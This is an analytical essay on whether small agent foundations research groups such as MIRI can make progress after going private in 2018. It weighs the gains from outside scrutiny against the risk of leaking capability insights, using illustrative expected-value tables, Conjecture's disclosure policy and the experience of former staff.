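# Whether Small Alignment Theory Groups Can Make Progress Without Outside Scrutiny

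## What is agent foundations research, and when did it go private?

Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of how idealised agents reason, make decisions, and model a world that contains them. Its researchers hope to help make very capable AI systems safe by working out in advance what it would take for such a system to pursue the goals its makers intend (the problem of AI alignment). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, founded the field and led it for many years. MIRI normally published its results until November 2018, when it announced that it would keep most new ones private.

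Only a few dozen people have worked on agent foundations at any time, so the field had few competent readers even while its papers were public. Whether a group that small can keep making progress when almost nobody else can see its work depends largely on what kind of results it produces and how outsiders could have helped.

### Formal problems about agents

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) was the field's first agenda. MIRI presented it that December, along with six supporting papers, in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). The words "agent foundations" were added to the title only in July 2016, to distinguish the agenda from a second one that MIRI planned to pursue in parallel.

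The agenda starts from a doubt that testing alone can show a system will behave well. In 2002 Bird and Layzell described an evolutionary search program meant to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program turned the tracks of its circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation that left out those tracks would not have revealed this. Soares and Fallenstein argued that a system smarter than its designers would find stranger shortcuts, so good behaviour in trials could never be enough. In their view, the designers would also need a formal account of why the system should behave well outside those trials.

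The largest part of the agenda covers four subjects. Research on realistic world-models studies how an agent should learn about an environment that contains it. In the standard idealisation, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, the agent is outside the environment. It receives one bit at a time, predicts the next, and considers every environment that a computer could simulate. An agent inside the environment has to consider only environments that could contain it, and in 2014 nobody had formally described that set. Decision theory studies ideal procedures for choosing. MIRI's main proposal in this area is functional decision theory (FDT), under which an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anything runs or predicts that procedure. Vingean reflection is reasoning about agents more intelligent than the reasoner, which a program must do to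 design its own successor. A reasoner has logical uncertainty when it has not worked out everything that follows from what it knows.

None of this explains how to build a machine, and Soares and Fallenstein did not claim that it does. They wanted to do for general intelligence what Claude Shannon had done for computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Shannon described an ideal player that explores the tree of possible moves and works backwards from the outcomes. The tree is far too large to search in full, but Shannon's procedure gave programmers the concepts they needed to judge practical shortcuts.

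They also picked problems partly because so few others were studying them. They considered program verification crucial for highly reliable software, but left it out mainly because an active community already worked on it. This was a sensible way to use scarce effort, but it also meant that the field began with hardly any outside researchers who could review its work.

### Deconfusion

MIRI calls the goal of this research "deconfusion". MIRI (2018), in a strategy update written in the voice of its executive director, Nate Soares, defined this as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Soares gave infinity as an example. A ten-year-old who wonders what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation is confused, as were the best mathematicians of 1700. Students today can avoid this confusion because Georg Cantor and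 others worked out coherent concepts that can be taught.

Soares's central comparison is with electromagnetism. Michael Faraday discovered a wide range of electrical and magnetic phenomena, guided by an intuition that he could convey only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work, invented a formal language for it, and condensed it into what Soares counts as three lines. Physicists could then learn the theory without repeating Faraday's work. Soares compared most of MIRI's current research to Faraday's stage and openly called it a form of rambling.

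The comparison helps show what success would look like, but it is weak evidence that MIRI was on the way there. People remember Faraday's notebooks because Maxwell later built on his ideas, and notebooks that led nowhere are forgotten. Maxwell could do this only because he had Faraday's work to read. For a group about to go private, the episode supports patience with half-formed ideas better than it supports keeping them from outsiders.

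### A worked example: the digits of pi

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) is an example of finished deconfusion work. It addresses how a reasoner can assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that it has not yet proved or refuted. One of its examples is the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Someone who has not computed the digit has no reason to favour any of the ten possibilities, so a confidence of about 10% seems right.

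Ordinary probability theory rules that answer out. It requires that if A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B). Call the claim φ, and suppose it is true. A long enough calculation then proves it, and a provable statement follows from any premise, including 1 + 1 = 2. So Pr(φ) must be at least Pr(1 + 1 = 2), which is 1. If φ is false, the same argument gives its negation probability 1, so Pr(φ) must be 0. A probability of 10% is therefore impossible for φ, as it is for any statement that can be proved or refuted. The rules fit only a reasoner who has already drawn every possible conclusion. I. J. Good had noticed the problem by 1950.

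Garrabrant and colleagues replaced those rules with a weaker requirement, framed as a stock market. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price is the reasoner's probability for the statement. A theorem prover gradually adds to a list of proven statements. Every day the reasoner posts new prices, and traders, which are computer programs, place orders to buy or sell. A trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit it, where "efficient" means roughly that the trader's running time grows at most polynomially with the number of days.

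The 10% follows from that requirement. Suppose the reasoner kept pricing "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" at 5 cents for digits too remote to compute in time. As far as anyone can tell, about one such claim in ten is true. A simple program could buy a share in each claim for 5 cents and collect 10 cents on average, so its winnings would grow without limit. If the price stayed at 20 cents, a program could profit by selling. Only prices that settle near 10 cents leave nothing to exploit, provided no fast method can predict the digits.

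In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter account of the same work, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) listed twelve properties that writers on the subject had wanted from a good reasoner. They designed the logical inductor to have two of them: a computer can run it, and no efficient betting strategy can beat it indefinitely. The other ten followed, including consistency in the limit and a tendency for the reasoner to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones.

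That is a strong result for so small an assumption, but most of the guarantees hold only eventually, with poor bounds on how long that takes. For the 87,653rd digit in particular, the theorem does not guarantee a sensible price by any useful date. Garrabrant and colleagues called the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Soares agreed but did not mind. In MIRI's 2018 update, he wrote that he was excited that he and his colleagues could now write down a theory of how to assign sane probabilities to mathematical facts, rather than by any particular theorem in the paper. They could not have written down any such theory a few years earlier.

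### How many people do this

The 2014 agenda had two authors and *Logical Induction* had five, all writing for MIRI. In 2018 MIRI counted only three other teams dedicated to technical AI alignment of any kind, at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of California, Berkeley. MIRI took on 6 interns and 30 summer fellows that year, but they were mostly potential recruits, not staff.

The field was still small five years later. In *What's next for the field of agent foundations* (2023), Ammann, Gietelink Oldenziel and MacDermott discussed how to strengthen it, and MacDermott thought progress was likely, in part because so few person-hours had gone into it. They used the name more broadly than MIRI had, to include any conceptual or formal work on agency, so the number of people in the field depends on which definition one uses.

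The most detailed recent figures come from Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025). It names eight people under agent foundations and gives no estimate of total staff there. For neighbouring lines of work it does give estimates, in full-time equivalents:

- 1 to 10 on tiling agents, the study of systems that modify themselves without losing their goals;
- 1 to 10 on natural abstractions, a theory of how different minds could come to share concepts;
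- 3 on the learning-theoretic agenda, a mathematical theory of agents associated with Vanessa Kosoy.

Adding these to the eight names gives between 13 and 31. The true total is slightly lower because Abram Demski and Sam Eisenstat appear on more than one list. The same review estimates more than 500 for work on training current models to behave better. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and used public information, so anyone working in private would be missing.

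The work has continued since. Dovetail, one of the newer groups, describes its mission as foundational mathematics that explains the nature of AI agents, according to *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science*. The *Agent foundations* index on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading the forum LessWrong, lists an April 2026 paper by Kosoy and a May 2026 request, with one comment, for papers on general formalisations of agency.

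### The policy of November 2018

MIRI was cautious about releasing its results even before it had a policy on disclosure. Anna Salamon, a member of its board, recalled that the group had tried "paranoidly" to make sure that logical induction was not dangerous before releasing it. On 22 November 2018, MIRI adopted a policy of "nondisclosed-by-default" research, under which most of what its staff discovered would "remain internal-only unless there is an explicit decision" to publish it. Such a decision would usually be based on a specific safety benefit that MIRI expected from the release.

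At the same time, MIRI announced a second research programme, based on ideas from Benya Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares. Its staff were writing software to test their intuitions and looking for foundations for optimisation that were more transparent than those of current machine learning. MIRI said it would not share the technical details any time soon. Agent foundations research continued alongside this programme, but the change affected it too. Soares mentioned in passing that he had solved the original version of the tiling problem from the 2014 agenda, and said that a paper would be out soon or "at least, eventually."

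MIRI gave five reasons for the policy. It was in a hurry to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe). It doubted that half-formed ideas would help a wider audience much, just as Faraday's journals could not replace Maxwell's equations. It expected its researchers to reach important insights sooner if they did not have to write expositions or justify their intuitions to the public. It thought that deconfusion might produce capability insights (ideas that help someone build more powerful AI), and had found that its staff thought more freely when they did not have to worry about this. Finally, even if such a worry turned out to be silly, the policy let researchers share an idea with colleagues first and judge its safety only before a wider release.

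The remark about freer thinking bears most on how research gets done, and it rested on the researchers' own impressions. MIRI had held closed retreats, where everyone understood that nothing would leave the room, and participants reported that their brainstorming ranged further. This is believable, and David Manheim, replying to the announcement, described the same strain in biosecurity, where people must keep what they think about separate from what they discuss. But people who feel freer may have worse ideas as well as better ones, and MIRI offered no comparison of what the open and closed sessions had produced. Soares acknowledged that the whole case was an explanation of how he saw the decision, and he did not claim that his reasons would persuade any rational person to do the same.

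He was as candid about the costs:

- Recruiting would suffer, because with less shared work there would be fewer trial collaborations in which to find and judge new researchers.
- MIRI would give up some of the good it did by speeding the progress of researchers elsewhere.
- It would get less scientific insight and feedback from visitors, remote scholars and researchers at other institutions.
- Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved their money.
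- Secrecy would bring overhead, both logistical and social.

MIRI expected these drawbacks to be substantial. It planned to work hard to offset some of the harm to recruiting through internships, the summer fellowship and 4.5-day workshops for computer scientists. It was not very worried about depriving other researchers of its work, since few of them seemed to benefit from its papers. It would "probably" bear the full effect of the other drawbacks, which were less feedback, less funding and more overhead. MIRI had put up with publishing for years to avoid these problems. By 2018 its funding was less tight and outreach seemed less like its job, and it expected working privately to bring a significant net gain in speed.

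MIRI foresaw the loss of outside feedback but proposed nothing to replace it. The decision to keep research private looked drastic to outsiders. The Axios article *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* reported that MIRI was the first AI research group to stop openly publishing all of its findings. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told Axios that the move seemed useful, if only because the community would get data on its consequences.

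### What outsiders could have supplied

There are several kinds of feedback, and a group can lose one while keeping another. Outside scrutiny here means examination of the work by people who neither belong to the group nor depend on it. A published paper gets no such scrutiny if nobody reads it, and a group can get scrutiny without publishing by showing its work to a referee in confidence. Outside scrutiny might have four benefits.

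The most familiar benefit of outside scrutiny is finding errors. A proof may contain a gap, or a definition may include a case its author never considered. Colleagues can in principle catch such errors, and in a field of theorems they often will, but outsiders have different blind spots. When Bensinger (2018) posted the announcement to LessWrong as *On MIRI's new research directions*, a reader, John Maxwell, made a comparison with NASA. Engineers there would have three independent teams write the same program and let the versions vote, on the theory that the same bug was unlikely to appear in the same place in all three. Maxwell suggested that several alignment teams would be unlikely to overlook the same fatal flaw. This depends on how independent the teams are, since people who learned the subject from the same few papers may all overlook it.

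Testing whether the work is relevant is harder in this field than testing whether it is correct. Every theorem about logical induction could be correct even if the market criterion had no bearing on any AI system that anyone will build, and no proof can settle whether it does. MIRI admitted that, for the moment, its progress had to be judged mostly by abstract arguments with little support from demonstrations, and guessed that most outsiders would see only academic interest in its new programme. Experiments don't easily settle the question either. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) found it hard even to think how an experiment would bear on the work, though a reader replied that experiments are how one learns whether a mathematical framework describes anything real. People therefore have to rely on judgement, and the way insiders were hired makes theirs less reliable. For years, MIRI required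 new staff to match its "research taste" very closely. If a group hires people because they find certain problems important, their later agreement that the problems are important is poor evidence.

New researchers also come from among outside readers. Donald Hobson, who also replied to Bensinger, pointed out that the people who will make the breakthroughs may not be researchers yet. A student who might join MIRI in five years reads its papers now, finds out whether the work suits them, and arrives having thought about relevant problems for years. Hobson asked MIRI to put even rough scraps online once it was confident they were safe. A reader planning a dissertation on related problems understood the reasons for secrecy, but expected to find it frustrating to spend the dissertation on insights MIRI already had. MIRI's workshops and fellowships could partly replace published papers, but only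 for people who already knew enough to apply.

The last benefit is the arrival of tools from other fields. Logical induction is largely built from such tools. The idea that a reasoner's beliefs should not let a clever bookmaker guarantee it a loss goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who used it to justify ordinary probability theory. The philosophers Ian Hacking and Ellery Eells had called for a weaker version, suited to reasoners who do not know every logical fact, and Garrabrant and colleagues made that version the basis of their framework. MIRI's researchers found these ideas in the published literature, which a private group can still do. It is much harder to search for a method that one does not suspect exists. In 2023, MacDermott proposed sending junior alignment researchers to assist senior academics in subjects such as complexity science and information theory, and having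 each pair look for a connection between their fields. The academic would bring the method, and the assistant would know which problems were open and which obvious ideas had already failed. A private group can have a confidential referee check a proof, but it has to choose the referee, and it does not know beforehand who has a method it could use.

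## Could publishing this research speed up AI capabilities?

Axios called MIRI's policy of keeping its research private the most extreme reaction it had yet seen to concerns about dangerous research. In its 2018 update, MIRI used two analogies from mathematics to explain why its work might produce capability insights.

### The leak argument

MIRI expected to do most of its good if deconfusion eventually succeeded and gave AI researchers a clear account of how to build powerful optimisers (systems that search for ways to reach a target) and aim them at chosen tasks. That account might or might not open new routes to powerful AI.

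Interval arithmetic is an example of research that is harmless to publish. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so small errors build up. In interval arithmetic, a program replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound. Given a number between 3.9 and 4.1, it returns a square root between 1.97 and 2.03. Working out such rules takes careful thought, but people use them only to be sure that an error is no larger than they assumed. The rules don't make calculations faster, so discovering them carries no risk of speeding up the matrix multiplications inside neural networks. MIRI thought that if alignment theory is like this, it should share its results as widely as possible, especially once they were easy to explain.

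Alignment theory could suggest new research directions to people who only want more capable AI, if it helps them think about algorithms as probability theory does. Probability and statistics were central to the discovery of machine learning, and researchers still use them to think about their algorithms, even though probability theory cannot classify images by itself and a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it.

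MIRI then argued that it is very hard to predict which other ideas an insight will lead to, since they may follow five or ten years later. It concluded that it should be cautious about releasing results and delay them, possibly for a very long time. It did not argue for permanent secrecy, and accepted that its findings would have to reach the people building AI to do any good. It also accepted that waiting would leave others less time to build on the findings and make duplicated work more likely.

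The analogies show that both outcomes are possible, but they don't show how likely either is. Probability theory is an example chosen with hindsight, and plenty of mathematics never led to a capable machine. Probability theory was also about three centuries old when neural networks became good at classifying images. If its founders had kept it private for ten years, machine learning would probably have arrived at about the same time.

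The danger also varies with the type of result. In its second research programme, MIRI wanted to find foundations for optimisation that applied as broadly as gradient descent, the step-by-step method of reducing errors by which neural networks learn. It was not trying to match current methods on speed or efficiency, but a new general method of optimisation is still much closer to a capability insight than a theory of how confident to be about the digits of π. MIRI applied the same default of non-disclosure to both.

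### Researchers who censor themselves

MIRI also argued that working in public can keep researchers from having some ideas at all. Many of its staff knew that their work might lead to capability insights. Thinking through the consequences of a new idea takes a lot of effort, so they rarely did it and tended to flinch away from the idea itself. MIRI compared working in public to asking one's brain only for ideas that are fine to share with everybody, which excludes every idea that is "only probably safe". It suspected that the excluded ideas might include most of the deep insights it was looking for.

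The evidence is weak. It consists of the researchers' own reports, including those from the closed retreats, with no comparison to open sessions. Soares, one of the people who reported the inhibition, was also arguing for the policy. MIRI did not say how many retreats it had held or how many people had attended. A retreat also takes people away from their usual work and puts them in a room together for days, which could improve brainstorming even if everyone planned to publish the results.

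The fear of speeding up AI capabilities came partly from MIRI, which encouraged its staff to treat insights near alignment as potentially relevant to capabilities until proven harmless. Someone who thought a theorem about agents was very unlikely to help an AI company would have little reason to hold back. Secrecy can make researchers less inhibited, but a better estimate of the danger might also help.

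Other people reported similar fears. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines*, an October 2023 essay, complained that almost anything can be described as speeding up AI, and that this was paralysing alignment researchers. The essay supports MIRI's claim that researchers censor themselves, but it doesn't show that a secrecy policy helps. Two people who worked under secrecy at MIRI described new obstacles.

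In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), Jessica Taylor recalled that researchers were told not to ask colleagues what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. They were supposed to talk to an executive, who could connect people with similar projects. Taylor also recalled pressure not to publish a blog post estimating when advanced AI would arrive. She worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, before the public announcement. Commenters disputed other parts of her essay.

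Thomas Kwa joined MIRI in September 2022 and described his first year there in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023). Soares loosely mentored Kwa's team but kept most of his own detailed models from it because he considered them close to capability insights. The team worried that if its members talked to other alignment researchers, Soares's and Yudkowsky's way of thinking might spread through that community to OpenAI and speed up its work. Before sharing an idea, they would have needed a long conversation about which earlier ideas it came from and whose they were, so they had little incentive to share anything. Kwa concluded that they had been too cautious and had too little evidence that ideas would leak this way.

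These two people's recollections are no more rigorous than the reports from the retreats, but they point to a flaw in the argument that working in private lets people think more freely. That holds only if people within the group can talk to one another. If the secrecy extends to colleagues, researchers still have to vet their ideas, and they get less help with them.

### Useless now, dangerous later

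MIRI also wrote that working AI researchers were not using logical induction or functional decision theory, and were not supposed to. This is consistent with withholding the research in case it later helps AI developers, because MIRI considered its current results too confused to be useful and expected the danger to come from the clear theory they might lead to. In 1700, probability theory was similarly no help in building a machine that recognised cats, but it was part of the path to one.

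This makes the position consistent but hard to test, because any unused result can be explained as not yet useful. It also weakens the case for withholding early results in particular. They are furthest from any application, and a reader who spots a mistaken assumption at that stage can save years of work. A finished theory would be the most dangerous to publish, but it is also what MIRI most wanted AI developers to have.

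MIRI granted one exception. If deep learning was already close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, MIRI's ideas would have little time to influence capabilities. Their main value would then be whatever they could contribute directly to the safety of deep-learning systems. Soares thought this scenario was plausible, but he was not comfortable choosing a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon.

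AI has since developed much as described in that exception. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) attributed large gains in mathematics and programming to combining large-scale pretraining, in which a network learns to predict huge amounts of data, with reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards. By late 2026 this approach had greatly advanced AI, with no visible contribution from agent foundations.

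Soares's reply also applies to secrecy, which works well only if AGI is far off. In that case, a long delay has little downside and might prevent harm. If AGI is near, the delay prevents little harm, and the results may come out too late for anyone to use. By late 2026, a distant AGI looked like the wrong assumption. The main reason to doubt this argument against secrecy is that MIRI's exception assumed people would need years to turn a theory into a working system. If AI can do more of that work, an old theorem could become useful much sooner, for safety as well as for capabilities.

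### Has it ever happened?

Nobody appears to have documented agent foundations research making a leading AI system more capable. The nearest example may be the work of Meulemans and colleagues, a team based mainly at Google. They studied how an agent can predict other agents that are also predicting it, which leads to endless simulation if each agent simulates the others.

To avoid this, they drew on reflective oracles, which Benya Fallenstein and colleagues had described in 2015 and which MIRI counts among its contributions. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. Meulemans and colleagues also constructed an alternative to it and proved results about idealised agents that regard themselves as part of the world they predict. Such an agent can cooperate with an exact copy of itself in the prisoner's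 dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. The paper was purely theoretical and did not include a more capable AI system.

Seven of the same researchers followed it with an experiment. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) tested a learning algorithm partly inspired by the earlier framework. The agents played the prisoner's dilemma in matches of 100 rounds. They played half of these matches against another learning agent and half against a randomly chosen fixed strategy that responded only to the previous round. The agents had to work out what kind of opponent they had, and they learned to cooperate with each other.

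A standard reinforcement learning method that used none of this theory also learned to cooperate under the same training. When Weis and colleagues removed the fixed strategies, or told the agents whom they were facing, the agents learned to betray each other. The agents learned to cooperate because they had to identify varied opponents, and they didn't need the new algorithm to do so. So even this experiment doesn't show that ideas from agent foundations made an AI system more capable.

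The example gives MIRI's argument some support. Google researchers found a use for reflective oracles about ten years after their publication, which fits MIRI's warning that consequences can take five or ten years to appear. The lack of a documented case of such work speeding up AI is also imperfect evidence, because companies need not reveal where their ideas come from and nobody outside MIRI could have used the results it kept private. But logical induction had been public for ten years by 2026, and reflective oracles for longer. If such work readily sped up AI, some sign of it should probably have appeared by now.

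A clearer case comes from interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained neural networks. In December 2022, a paper proposed H3, an alternative to the attention mechanism that most language models used to relate the words in a text. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation with attention, but little more than doubles it with H3. H3's designers credited Anthropic's research on induction heads, the parts of a language model that help it continue patterns from earlier in a text. A follow-up paper on a design called Hyena also credited work on understanding language models.

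*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* (2023) discussed both papers as a possible example of safety research speeding up AI. Its author doubted at the time that either paper would bring advanced AI much closer, or that this type of architecture would become the state of the art, but took the risks of publishing more seriously as a result. The case shows that it is possible for safety research to speed up AI, but it is a limited guide to agent foundations because interpretability researchers study the same networks that AI companies want to improve. A theorem about an idealised agent would usually need several more steps before an engineer could use it.

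### What a small readership changes

Nonlinear, an incubator for projects concerned with the long-term future, summarised writing on information hazards, which are risks from spreading true information. In one of the essays it covered, the value of a public statement about a possible catastrophe is how much the statement improves humanity's chances of survival through better preparation, minus how much it helps people who might cause the catastrophe. Publishing a research result can be judged the same way.

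Suppose 50 people read a new theorem. Each has a 2% chance of sending back a correction or extension that adds 10 units of safety, and a 0.1% chance of finding a capability insight that removes 100 units. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. The expected benefit is 50 × 0.02 × 10 = 10 units and the expected harm is 50 × 0.001 × 100 = 5 units, so publishing has an expected net gain of 5 units. With only 5 readers, the benefit is 1, the harm is 0.5, and the net gain is 0.5.

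A small readership therefore reduces the benefit and the danger together, but it can't change whether publishing does more good than harm. That depends on how the two chances compare for each reader. In this example, publishing breaks even when the chance of finding a capability insight is 0.2%, and does more harm than good above that. MIRI and its critics could agree about everything else and still disagree about whether that chance is 0.1% or 0.3%.

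Writing a paper also takes the same amount of time however few people read it. If that time is worth 2 units, publishing to 5 readers becomes a net loss. The last row of the table shows the result if the authors instead choose 5 experts, each with a 20% chance of helping and a 0.01% chance of causing a leak.

| Readers (all figures illustrative) | Benefit | Harm | Writing cost | Net value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
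| 50 general readers | 10 | 5 | 2 | +3 |
| 5 general readers | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | −1.5 |
| 5 chosen experts | 10 | 0.05 | 2 | +7.95 |

MIRI's belief that few outsiders benefited from its papers is therefore a reason to spend less time writing them, not to fear publishing them. A group in that position could post rough notes, as Hobson suggested. If the notes took 0.2 units to prepare, publishing to 5 readers would again be slightly worthwhile.

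The example leaves out future readers. A theorem with five readers today may have thousands in ten years. Nonlinear's summary notes that it is much easier to disclose a secret than to make published information secret again, which justifies some extra caution when the danger is uncertain. Future readers can also correct mistakes, but the corrections may come too late to affect how people build AI.

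### Between publishing and silence

The table's last row suggests that choosing the right readers could matter more than deciding whether to publish. The options in Nonlinear's summary include sharing only part of a result, sharing it with selected people, and developing it further while postponing the decision. MIRI wanted to keep similar options open. It mentioned other closed safety groups as possible recipients and invited outside researchers working on the same problems to get in touch.

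Staged release combines several of these options. For a theorem, a trusted referee might first check the proof in confidence. A few alignment groups could then spend a year looking for ways to misuse it, and the authors would publish it if nobody found a serious one. The groups would find only the more obvious dangers in that time if MIRI is right that consequences can take five or ten years to appear, but the authors would have a deadline for deciding. Computer security researchers often keep a software flaw quiet until a fix is available, but a theorem about agents has no fix to wait for, so under MIRI's policy it could stay private indefinitely if nobody made a decision.

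Conjecture, a London company founded in 2021 to work on alignment, published a much more detailed policy than MIRI's. Everything it works on falls into one of three levels:

- *Secret* information goes only to individuals on a written list.
- *Private* information goes to particular groups, which may include other alignment organisations.
- *Public* information can go to anyone.

A coordinator, initially company head Connor Leahy, can access every secret and private project. Anyone can ask for a new project to be secret, and the coordinator needs a good reason to refuse.

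Conjecture keeps the lists short because each added person makes a leak more likely. Suppose each of 30 employees has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets. If their chances are independent, the probability that nobody leaks is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. At 95% each it falls to 21%, and at 90% to 4%. The same calculation applies to a group that shares results with several trusted organisations, since each has its own staff.

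Conjecture's main examples of dangerous information are code, techniques and theories that make neural networks train faster. Few results in agent foundations resemble these. But Conjecture initially keeps secret any project that could "conceivably lead to capabilities progress", and under MIRI's leak argument that could include almost any theorem. The accompanying advice is less strict, and lets employees discuss an idea when it would help alignment and is unlikely to improve capabilities. Conjecture also acknowledged the downside of secrecy, writing that 99% of ideas are "brain food" whose whole value comes from sharing them.

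Under Conjecture's policy, private information can become public only if everyone on the project and a strong majority of trusted people outside the company agree. Conjecture was still recruiting these outsiders when it published the policy, and it named the alignment researchers Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth as possibilities. To judge whether a release was safe, they would have to understand the work, so they could also point out that it was wrong or irrelevant. This would give a private group some outside scrutiny, but only once it wanted to publish, and only from people in the same small community.

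A group also has good reason to write such rules before it has a secret to protect. By the time it realises that a result is dangerous, members may already have shared it in documents, emails and conversations with visitors. Going quiet at that point can also draw attention to the discovery. Conjecture warns of this in its policy, for projects that move from public to secret, and adds that without written rules, employees face social penalties for keeping anything to themselves.

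Kwa nevertheless suggested that a group like his could work in public until it began producing impressive results, and only then go private. He thought his team was unlikely to produce a breakthrough all at once, so there would be some warning. A group can follow this plan and still prepare its rules in advance. It can appoint a coordinator, choose its confidential referees and agree on what would count as a warning sign, while continuing to publish until it sees one.

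## How much useful response did open publication draw?

Publishing until a warning sign appears is worthwhile only if readers respond usefully. MIRI had about four years, between its first agenda and its 2018 policy, to find out whether they would, and it helped build a public forum for the discussion. Some of its staff concluded that most readers had contributed little, so MIRI would not lose much by going private.

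### The case that little was lost

Buck Shlegeris gives the fullest version of this argument in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, a public question-and-answer session from November 2019. He split his time at MIRI between recruitment and technical work, most of it undisclosed. He answered for himself and did not clear his replies with colleagues.

Shlegeris worried very little about losing criticism from people who would not have engaged deeply with MIRI's work anyway. He worried more that secrecy made it harder for very engaged outsiders to help. His example was Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, who had contributed significantly to MIRI's research. Shlegeris thought it a shame that MIRI would now have less access to Christiano's ideas about its problems.

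Shlegeris doubted that established academics could fill the gap. MIRI seemed to get very little out of dealing with academic decision theorists, perhaps because the two groups were interested in different questions. Physicists have had a long time to learn which kinds of argument go wrong, but he thought alignment had no comparable research culture. He therefore found it plausible that people with different intuitions should work separately for a while and hope that some of them produce something that persuades the others.

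He acknowledged that by engaging with critics less than it could, MIRI was probably raising the chance that it was "barking completely up the wrong tree". He thought the gamble was worth taking, because if MIRI was onto something, it should pursue it wholeheartedly.

This reasoning mostly leaves out the case where MIRI is wrong, which is when criticism is most valuable. Suppose there is a 20% chance that MIRI's direction is right, and that working privately makes success 20% more valuable. If an ordinary success is worth 1, the expected gain from privacy is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. In the other 80% of cases, suppose critics have a 10% chance of moving the group to a direction worth 0.5. The expected loss from working without them is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.04, which cancels the gain. These numbers are only illustrative, but the result depends heavily on whether the group would change course when its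 critics were right.

Shlegeris thought MIRI didn't change its strategy much after talking to highly engaged people with very different views, such as Christiano, though individual researchers often changed their minds. He sometimes changed his own after talking to people who weren't very engaged. So critics were evidently telling MIRI's staff things they found persuasive. If MIRI rarely acted on what they said, that limits what it could gain from more criticism, but it doesn't show that the critics had little to offer.

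### Karnofsky's experience of public debate

Shlegeris supported his view with an essay by Holden Karnofsky, who led the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In 2007 Karnofsky had attacked large foundations for keeping their reasoning confidential. He believed then that useful knowledge was spread among many people, so the best way to reach the truth was to publish one's views in detail and invite as many people as possible to respond.

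After nearly a decade of publishing openly, Karnofsky could hardly think of a case in which a public comment from an unexpected source had raised an important new consideration and changed his organisation's views. The organisation did get a lot of valuable criticism, but from a small number of people who followed its work closely and usually had some relationship with its staff outside public debate. Other comments were often reasonable but familiar, seemingly unreasonable, or hard to understand. Karnofsky accepted that the people who made them might sometimes be right, and that his organisation might be at fault for not learning from them.

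He nevertheless kept publishing, and was glad to. People who learned how he thought from public material could later become the well-informed critics he relied on, and he wondered how the next generation of critics would develop if all the serious conversations happened offline. Writing for the public also forced him to clarify his thinking and often got him better feedback from people who already knew the work. Commenters on the essay added that Open Philanthropy's published research had saved them from repeating it, and one estimated that this had saved months.

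Karnofsky's experience is a better argument for expecting little from strangers' comments than for keeping research private. Counting useful comments leaves out readers who later become collaborators, whom Hobson worried about losing.

Karnofsky argued that his organisation had tried so hard to explain itself that lack of effort could not be the reason it got so little useful response. Shlegeris reported a similar response at MIRI, but acknowledged that MIRI had put "much less effort into explaining ourselves publicly".

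How easily outsiders can give useful criticism also depends on the subject. A stranger usually needs a lot of background about the charity and the alternatives to criticise a grant, but mainly needs to know the mathematics to find a gap in a proof. On LessWrong, for example, one reader suggested mentioning defensive forecasting as a precursor of logical induction. Defensive forecasting is an older technique for choosing probabilities so that a betting strategy can't profit from them. MIRI's researchers may well have known about it already, but a reader can point out this kind of connection in one sentence without following the group's work for years.

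### Who took part

MIRI's first public venue for this research was the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum. According to the forum's *Welcome new contributors*, MIRI wanted a transparent site that newcomers could find and join directly. But many of the early users had already belonged to a closed email group on decision theory or written about the subject on LessWrong.

The AI Alignment Forum replaced the old site in 2018. Its founders said that the old site's design had made it harder to bring in new researchers, and that they wanted people from other schools of alignment research to talk to one another. By the forum's third anniversary in 2021, according to its *Welcome & FAQ!*, several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, or about 4.5 comments per post.

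The forum's users also liked agent foundations. One of the top-voted posts was *Embedded Agents*, from a series by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI about agents that are part of the world they reason about. During the forum's test phase, 34 users rated from 1 to 5 how often they wanted to see different types of post. New theory of the kind that MIRI or the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley produced scored highest, at 4.4, just ahead of new machine-learning research on alignment, at 4.2. Clearer explanations of earlier research scored 3.7.

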